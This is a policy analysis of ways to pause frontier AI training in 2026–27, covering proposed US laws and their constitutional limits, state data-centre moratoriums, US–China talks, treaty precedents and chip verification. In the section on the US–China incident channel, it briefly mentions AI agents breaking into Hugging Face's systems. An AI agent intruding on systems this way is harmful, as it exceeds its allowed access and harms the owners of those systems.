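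An understaffed or unwilling agency with only a conditional power to halt training runs would let them all through. To stop one, it would have to notice that the company's safeguards had not kept up with its plans, gather the evidence and act before the run was far advanced. If CAISI had instead used the SAFE AI Act to cap growth in training compute at threefold a year, the company would have to wait about two years to use ten times as much compute as in its last run (3^2.1 ≈ 10).

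Any of these laws would need penalties scaled to the cost of the training run. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The same maximum in a law on training would add only about 40% to the daily cost of this run, and a company that expected to win the race might pay it.

A law's threshold determines how many small companies it affects. Hot Air quotes a critic who says that sample legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second at $2 an hour, a run of that size costs about $5.6 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $56 million. The AI Kill Switch Act applies only if training cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at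 least $500 million from the system in the previous year. These conditions protect start-ups, but the revenue test would also exempt a new frontier model, which has earned nothing, so a high compute threshold without a revenue test would suit a pause better.

### Free speech

A developer would probably argue first that a halt to training violates the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Supreme Court has also protected the means of producing speech, striking down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983. A developer could argue that the chips it uses for training deserve the same protection.

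The government's best reply is that a halt restricts what a machine does, regardless of what its owner wants to express. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Courts usually allow such a restriction if it serves an important purpose and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and gave considerable weight to Congress's security concerns.

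A pause with a threshold based on compute or hacking ability would have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Courts would be much more likely to strike down a threshold based on a model's opinions, or on how well it argues for them, because the government would be restricting speech for its content.

### How much Congress can delegate

The major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's demand for clear authority from Congress, is a serious obstacle to using an old statute to halt training. A new statute can overcome it by explicitly giving an agency that power. Amodei's principles and the Sanders bill are both explicit enough. The SAFE AI Act is less explicit, because it gives CAISI the power to set "bounds" on inputs. If CAISI set the bound at zero, a developer could argue that Congress had authorised it to limit training but not to stop it.

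Congress must also give an agency some principle to follow, but the courts have accepted broad ones. In 2001 the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". A power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattack or biological weapons would be at least as specific.

Vague wording would be a bigger problem in the Sanders bill because of its prison terms. Criminal laws must give people fair notice of what they forbid. An engineer could reasonably ask whose performance a model must exceed, and in how many domains. Numerical thresholds would help, as would requiring prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew what the model could do.

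### Compensation for idle data centres

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A developer with a million chips idled by a pause would surely seek compensation, but the precedents are against it. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines it considered non-essential so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. The Supreme Court decided in 1958 that the government owed the owners no compensation. A pause would do less damage to a data centre than the closures did to the mines, because the chips could still run existing models.

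A pause with a fixed end date would be easier to defend in court than the open-ended one in the Sanders bill. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment, but it also suggested that courts should be especially sceptical of moratoriums longer than a year.

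Destroying a finished model is more drastic, since its weights may have cost billions of dollars. But in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order people to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease dangerous to apple orchards, without paying them for the trees. To rely on this precedent, the government would have to show that the model was a comparable danger to others.

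### Federal and state law

Congress can override state AI laws, so the argument over preemption is mostly about whether it should. A federal law can set minimum requirements that states may add to, or it can bar states from going further. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting.

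None of the three bills proposed after the elections would override stronger state laws. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants a federal minimum, and would leave companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. That liability would give a developer a reason to hold off on a dangerous training run even if no agency had blocked it.

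A federal law that lets states set stricter rules can leave companies with 50 sets of rules, which is hardest on small developers that can't afford lawyers in every state. A federal law that bars stricter state rules is a greater risk for supporters of a pause. If Congress passed a weak testing law of this kind in 2027, states might no longer be able to adopt a power to halt training, and the federal government would not have that power either.

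## Moratoriums on data centres

No American state clearly has the power to order a developer to stop training, but states issue many of the permits that data centres need, and in 2026 some began to withhold them. Moratoriums on building data centres are the only AI moratoriums that American governments have adopted. They can slow training only by limiting the supply of new computing power. Developers measure a data centre's size by the rate at which it can draw electricity, in megawatts (MW). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

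### New York

On 14 July 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, the country's first statewide moratorium on data centres. It required the state's environment department to set aside applications for discretionary permits (ones that officials may refuse) to build or expand data centres that can draw 50 MW or more. Applications already declared complete could go ahead. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) lists exemptions for sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A developer might argue that a site used only to train experimental models counts as research. If officials agreed, the order would stop data centres that serve customers but allow some that train new models, which is the opposite of what a training pause requires.

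Hochul expects the moratorium to last up to a year, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. The moratorium ends when the Department of Public Service finishes a review of data centres' effects on energy, water, air and noise. The order also does not affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can proceed. Developers could challenge the order in court, since it is unsettled whether a governor can suspend permits this way.

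New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would halt state permits for data centres of 20 MW or more for one year. It had not yet reached Hochul on 2 December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. She has until the end of the year to sign it, veto it or ask for changes.

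### Texas and the November elections

Texas matters much more to AI developers than New York does. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a CNN estimate that the state will host a quarter of America's planned AI construction. New York had only six data centres in planning in February, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026).

In August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, stopped approvals of new grid connections for data centres while ERCOT, the state's grid operator, audited the projects. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. This second pause worked badly. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that two campaign groups noticed some construction permits were still being issued. The regulator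 then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper.

The regulator resumed normal reviews in mid-November, before ERCOT had published its audit findings. Abbott had tied the pause on grid connections to that audit, which ERCOT plans to report on 10 December. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

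By then Abbott had lost the election of 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to halt all data-centre approvals until the legislature protected residents. She takes office on 19 January. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval. A bill supported by most of the Texas Senate would set rules on cooling, water and the grid from 1 September 2027. If Hinojosa starts her moratorium when she takes office and lifts it when those rules take effect, it will last about seven months.

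Other states may follow in January. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large projects by executive order on her first day. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that legislators are also discussing an 18-month moratorium, which colleagues called "dead on arrival" in July. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, also wants a moratorium, and Democrats will control the state's government. But Boan's *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027* reports that more than 100 data centres are already in the state's pipeline. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, has asked regulators to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it.

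| Measure | What it stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| New York order, July 2026 | State permits for sites of 50 MW or more | An environmental review with no deadline |
| New York bill, awaiting the governor | State permits for sites of 20 MW or more | One year passing |
| Texas grid pause, August 2026 | New grid connections | The ERCOT audit |
| Hinojosa's promised moratorium | All new approvals in Texas | New state laws |
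| Haaland's promised order | New large projects in New Mexico | New state rules |

Most of the restrictions are local. A tracker cited by Lansing (2026), in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*, counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later, though the total includes ordinary regulations as well as moratoriums. Lansing also reproduces a post saying local bans passed almost everywhere on election night. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) argues that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court because it excludes a lawful use of land, and that a temporary one is safer but may still fail if the town lacked the power to adopt it or used the wrong procedure.

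### The federal bill

Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on 24 June, with nine co-sponsors. Under the Senate bill, the construction or upgrading of AI data centres "may not commence or proceed" from the day the bill becomes law, whether or not an accident has occurred or AI has reached a capability threshold.

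The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 MW that have either liquid cooling or the equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, which is typical of AI hardware. Unlike the state measures, it would stop work already under way. It would probably stop a developer from replacing old chips with faster ones in an existing building, since this is a kind of upgrade.

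The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that met several conditions. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release. Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and policies would have to prevent AI from displacing them. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take public subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and win the consent of nearby communities. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. No Congress can bind a later one, though, so a future majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions.

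Neither version has made progress. The Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. As of the end of August, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no action since the bill was referred to committee. Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Lansing thinks the next Congress will very likely debate a national moratorium.

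### When a building halt would reach training

Suppose American developers have 10 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2026 and open another 5 GW each year, and that each project takes two years from approval to operation. The table compares two halts lasting all of 2027. One stops only new approvals, as the states have tried to do. The other stops all construction, as the federal bill would.

| End of year | No halt | Approvals stop in 2027 | All construction stops in 2027 |
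|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 2027 | 15 GW | 15 GW | 10 GW |
| 2028 | 20 GW | 20 GW | 15 GW |
| 2029 | 25 GW | 20 GW | 20 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 25 GW | 25 GW |

Stopping approvals has no effect on capacity until 2029, because the data centres due to open in 2027 and 2028 already have their permits. Stopping construction deprives developers of the same 5 GW two years earlier. In practice, the lag between stopping approvals and losing capacity varies a lot. Finke puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre at about four months, and a halt to approvals would affect such a project within the year, but most large projects take much longer.

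Very large training runs would still be possible even with a shortage of new data centres. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, by September, and Kern cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they can draw 618 megawatts. Assuming, for illustration, that each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, they can power about 410,000 chips. Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was more than 100,000 chips.

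A training run ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need a million such chips, drawing 1.5 GW, for five months. All eight Abilene buildings could power about 550,000 chips, so the same run would take about nine months there. A developer could shorten this by spreading the run over several campuses or using more efficient chips. A moratorium would therefore delay the largest runs without forbidding them, and better training methods could offset some of the delay.

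How much of the shortage fell on training would depend on how developers used their existing capacity, since the same chips can usually do both training and inference. A company with 1,000 MW might use 400 MW for training and 600 MW for inference. If customer demand grew by half and the company couldn't add capacity, serving everyone would leave only 100 MW for training. But the company could raise its prices, turn some customers away and keep training at 400 MW or more. A company that believes it is in a race would probably protect its training. In that case the moratorium would mostly make AI more expensive to use, and hurt newer developers that had not yet secured any data centres.

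Developers could also build elsewhere. WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) quotes the industry group Tech:NYC warning that New York's order would send investment to other places. Training is easy to move because nobody is waiting for an instant reply, so the site can be far from customers. In the example, Texas would approve about 1.25 GW of the 5 GW added each year. If it approved nothing for a year and half of those projects moved to other states, the country would have about 0.6 GW less capacity two years later than it would have had otherwise. A pause on grid connections also wouldn't cover projects with their own power plants, such as the gas plant Chevron is building for Microsoft in Texas.

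Official waiting lists for grid connections exaggerate the effect of these moratoriums on AI training, because they include projects that would never be built anyway. Kern reports that companies have asked to connect projects with a total demand of 474 GW to the Texas grid, more than five times its record peak. The state's chief utility regulator expects that much of this demand will never arrive, partly because companies submit the same project in several places.

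Developers could not avoid a national moratorium by moving to another state. The federal bill is also meant to keep them from moving abroad, by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Hardly any country has laws like the ones Sanders describes, so the export ban would at first cover almost the whole world. It would not stop foreign developers from using chips they already had or buying Chinese ones.

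### Electricity bills and extinction

Most of these moratoriums have little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. Hochul cited utility bills, water and noise. Hinojosa has also complained about the strain on water and electricity, and wants data centres to hire union workers and stop using confidentiality agreements. Reason's article disputes the concerns about water and energy. Sanders, by contrast, presented his bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill's findings quote the 2023 open letter and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Ocasio-Cortez also mentioned surveillance and sexual deepfakes.

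The motive for a moratorium affects what it takes to lift it. A developer can resolve a complaint about electricity bills by paying for its own power station, and one about water by changing its cooling system. New York's moratorium could end on schedule even if new models had become much more dangerous. The rules that replace it may also make the next data centres easier to build, because companies that follow them will have a stronger claim to a permit.

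People who want to pause training can reasonably disagree about whether to support these measures. The practical case in favour is that officials already have powers over land, water and the grid, and can measure a building's electricity use without judging what a model can do. Data centres are also hard to hide, and people who don't care about superintelligence will help to oppose them. A slower supply of chips would also give safety researchers more time before the largest training runs.

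The argument against a building moratorium is that it would take effect late and restrict the wrong thing. It would treat a data centre for medical chatbots the same as one for training the next frontier model, whereas Holliday and Fithian's plan would spare chips suited only to inference. A moratorium could also move training to countries where American regulators have no authority. Sanders has since taken a more direct approach with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

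## An agreement between states

A pause in the United States alone would leave Chinese developers free to keep training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. An international pause therefore needs both governments from the start, but other countries could join later.

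Neither government has offered to stop training. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in November that he and Xi Jinping both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump added that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Xi wants AI to stay under human control, a phrase that could cover anything from a hotline to a ban.

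If both countries halted development, the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, but China would have to stop while it was behind. American companies could also go on selling the better models they had already trained. China would probably want something in return, such as an end to the chip export controls that the United States relies on to stay ahead.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

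Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want a halt that lasts until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, its director could change a compute limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If the two governments disagreed about raising a limit, it would stay where it was.

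Other states would have a strong reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The compute limits are very low by today's standards:

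| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Developers need no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden without a special exemption |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden without a special exemption |

The illustrative figure for GPT-6 Astra, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, is 1,300 times the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the limit. The draft would thus return new training to the scale of several years ago, though people could keep using existing models. The separate limit on further training would stop developers from improving those models with a lot of reinforcement learning. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

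Within 120 days, members would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, under monitoring at declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners, but smaller monitored clusters might have to move. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so exempt clusters would be of little use for a forbidden training run. Factories could continue to make AI chips under supervision, whereas Holliday and Fithian's plan would end production of chips that can train frontier models. Allowing production preserves more of AI's benefits but makes it easier for a member to break the agreement and gain a lead before others can respond, which is known as breakout.

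The draft also restricts research, because better methods would gradually make a compute limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match GPT-6 Astra after about six and a half years (3^6.5 ≈ 1,300). A single discovery could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Members would forbid research that advanced general AI or made the agreement harder to verify. Approved runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an official list.

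The research limits are probably the hardest part to accept and enforce. Research is harder to inspect than chips because a researcher can develop an idea on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and they think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

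If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Concentrating chips at known sites would make them easier to disable, and the draft relies on this as a deterrent. The threat is credible against a small state, but much less so against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Those two would stay in the agreement mainly because each would know that if it resumed training, the other would too.

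Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows. Arms control has often developed this way, and governments could begin the first stage without agreeing on how dangerous superintelligence is.

### Two other designs

Two other proposals would allow some frontier work to continue. *Taking Control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combines a global cap on training compute with an international consortium that would research advanced AI under joint control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would let developers train above a compute threshold if auditors were satisfied with their models, security and management. Under the treaty, a network of national AI safety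 institutes could pause development that it judged too risky.

| Proposal | Above the compute limit | Does training stop when it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap, 2023 | Companies may not train; an international consortium continues research | Yes, for companies with runs above the cap |
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Companies may train if they pass audits | Only if the institutes order a pause |
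| Draft agreement, November 2025 | Nobody may train without an exemption | Yes |

The consortium would let governments share the benefits of advanced AI without racing for them. But American and Chinese scientists would have to build a strategically important technology together, even though their governments trusted each other too little to let companies build it separately. The consortium could also become a single point of failure if its safety work went wrong.

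The conditional treaty would be the easiest to sign, because no government would have to give up frontier training immediately, but it would also be the least certain to produce a pause. The institutes would need a test for alignment, which nobody has. Britain's institute cannot compel companies even in Britain, and the United States would have to let foreign officials help stop an American company's training run.

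### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Before the summit, Trump wrote that both he and China wanted to leave super intelligence, his preferred term for AI, "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

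The summit produced two announcements that match almost word for word, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each establishes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither quoted passage mentions limits on training. The White House calls the dialogue the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China's State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised one "in November 2026".

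Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. Sharing test methods could help with a later pause, because governments that use the same tests will find it easier to agree on a capability threshold.

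Trump and Xi discussed AI on time, in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue. Neither KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) nor Frudd's report on the trip mentions one.

The clearest result in Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding covers much more. But it restricts only how armed forces use AI, so developers could keep training ever larger models without violating it.

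Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ notes that he did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. They could in principle include a training limit, but the rest of the administration's policy makes that unlikely. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called American labs' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

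Xi's position is less clear. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays Xinhua's account that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with a pause, but also with a faster Chinese effort supervised by the Communist Party.

The incident channel may be the most useful of these measures. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He said both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to pass on. A joint halt after an accident would depend on the same reports, because both leaders would need to know about the accident.

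Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The agreement on military AI went a little further than September's results but did not address the race he describes. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

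### What other countries could do

Middle powers that train few frontier models could still put pressure on the countries that train many, because they control several choke points in the supply of AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory. Withholding any of these would slow American and Chinese developers within a few years. But the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all depend on the United States for military protection, which makes them unlikely to defy it.

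Middle powers could also set joint conditions on access to their markets. A group of countries could go further than the EU's AI Act and buy only from developers that let in outside evaluators and passed an audit before starting any training run above an agreed size. There is some legal precedent for judging a product by how it was made. In 2001 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges let the United States keep out shrimp from countries that did too little to protect sea turtles from fishing nets.

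Countries have more influence over a developer when they provide more of its revenue. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year, with 1% coming from one small country and 30% from a group of 30 countries. Defying the small country would cost the developer $1 billion a year, which it would hardly notice. Defying the group would cost $30 billion a year, or $2.5 billion for each month of delay the group demands. A company that expected a new model to bring in much more than that would still refuse.

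Market conditions would also affect the two superpowers unequally. The leading American companies sell access to models on their own servers, and a government can block that access fairly easily. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which people can copy anywhere. The group might therefore slow American developers more than Chinese ones, the outcome Washington fears most from any pause. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries that regulate American technology companies, and he would probably do so again.

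An international agency could apply one set of rules to everyone. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. António Guterres, then the UN secretary-general, supported the idea the following month. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but its proposal emphasized sharing the technology at least as much as restricting it.

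The IAEA is a weak model for imposing a pause in 2027. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, but it did not come into being until July 1957. Its compulsory inspections apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency with the same rules would mainly inspect countries that do not lead in AI, such as Canada and Brazil, and leave American and Chinese developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek free to continue. It would help to stop other countries from overtaking the United States and China during a pause, but it could not start one.

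The next global AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027, is the best-timed opportunity for middle powers to act together. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. This was close to a conditional pause, but it was voluntary and each company judged its own compliance. Getting governments to agree has been harder. The United States and Britain refused to sign even the general declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Geneva summit could more plausibly produce shared conditions for market access, or a decision to open negotiations, than a treaty.

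### Lessons from missiles, test bans and the ozone layer

The nuclear treaties worked best when they limited things that were easy to see. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, so finding even one later would prove a violation. It also allowed inspectors to watch the gates of a former missile factory for 13 years and, in some cases, X-ray vehicles as they left. A frontier data centre is as visible as a missile silo, but it is much harder to see whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one.

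The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a more worrying comparison. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were difficult to detect. That made the treaty easy to verify and accept, but it also let the arms race continue. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. An AI treaty that capped large training runs but did not restrict research would leave a similar way for AI development to continue.

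The superpowers also accepted these limits because they gave up little. By 1972 each could destroy the other, and a few hundred more missiles would not have changed that. The people in charge of AI see it differently. Trump said in November, "Whoever wins SI wins". If he is right, a small lead in AI is worth far more than a small advantage in missiles was, and states have more to gain by cheating.

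Fear could change this calculation. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and Finke cites a report that President Kennedy put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that governments negotiating an AI treaty would consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. Few public statements from Washington or Beijing suggest that either government sees AI that way, but an incident much worse than the Hugging Face break-in might persuade them.

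The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, succeeded partly because it was cheap. A few companies made most of the chemicals involved, and substitutes were expected soon. The first version required industrial countries only to halve their use by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries had ten more years to comply. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which is the best precedent for using market access to enforce an AI agreement. A pause on frontier AI would be harder to agree on because some people expect AI to bring global dominance, which nobody expected of refrigerants. It would also require an immediate stop, with no substitute for the models that developers hope to build.

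Even the ozone treaty was sometimes hard to police. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2013, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could do this because the gas stayed in the air, where anyone could measure it. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the air. The five-year delay did limited damage to the ozone layer, but a similar delay in AI would cover several generations of models.

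### Could a treaty take effect in 2027?

Past agreements give a rough idea of how long the process takes.

| Agreement | Talks opened | Signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Nov 1921 | Feb 1922 | Aug 1923 | 21 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 5 years |
| SALT I interim agreement | Nov 1969 | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 3 years |
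| INF Treaty | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | June 1988 | 6½ years |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | Dec 1994 | 12½ years |
| Montreal Protocol | Dec 1986 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 25 months |
| New START | May 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | 21 months |

The quickest comparable treaty took 21 months from the opening of talks to entry into force. If the United States and China opened talks in January 2027 and matched that, their treaty would take effect in October 2028. The two fastest modern examples both built on earlier agreements. New START reused many of START I's definitions and inspection methods, and the Montreal Protocol followed a framework convention that governments had signed in 1985. No government has yet negotiated over a text for an AI pause.

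A treaty in 2027 is still barely possible in theory. The Washington conference produced a naval treaty in three months, and the test ban took effect two months after it was signed. A treaty that matched both times would take five months, so talks would have to begin by the end of July. Talks that opened at the Geneva summit could meet that deadline. But the naval treaty had no inspections, and the test ban needed none on site. An AI treaty that depended on inspectors inside data centres would take much longer to write. Two-thirds of the US Senate would also have to approve it unless the president used another legal form.

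Governments can also stop without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union halted nuclear tests in November 1958, when their talks had barely begun, and the halt lasted nearly three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, after preparing in secret, and the following month set off the largest bomb in history. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later, both without waiting for a treaty or an inspection system.

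An international pause that began in 2027 would almost certainly take the form of an agreement between states. Trump and Xi could announce, perhaps after a serious accident, that their countries would not start any training run above a certain size for six months while officials worked on a permanent agreement. Xi could order Chinese companies to comply. Trump would need a new law, an untested use of an existing one, or the consent of a handful of American developers, some of which have said they would slow down if everyone else did.

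## Checking compliance and controlling chips

If Trump and Xi announced a six-month halt, each government would need to know that the other's developers had stopped. The scale of frontier training makes this possible, since the 100,000 or more chips that Fithian thinks GPT-6 Astra needed would be hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the job into tracking new chips as they leave the factory, finding those already sold, and checking what the chips at declared sites are doing. All three have to work, because a single unmonitored cluster of frontier size would be enough to break the pause.

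Most proposals concentrate on the declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Seven include stationing inspectors in data centres, but only three include inspecting chip factories and only two include looking for illegal trade in chips.

### From the factory to the data centre

Most of the companies that contribute to an AI chip have few or no rivals. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. ASML buys the machines' mirrors from a single supplier, the German firm Zeiss. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. This memory consists of stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory together, a step called advanced packaging. No other company can yet do this at a comparable scale.

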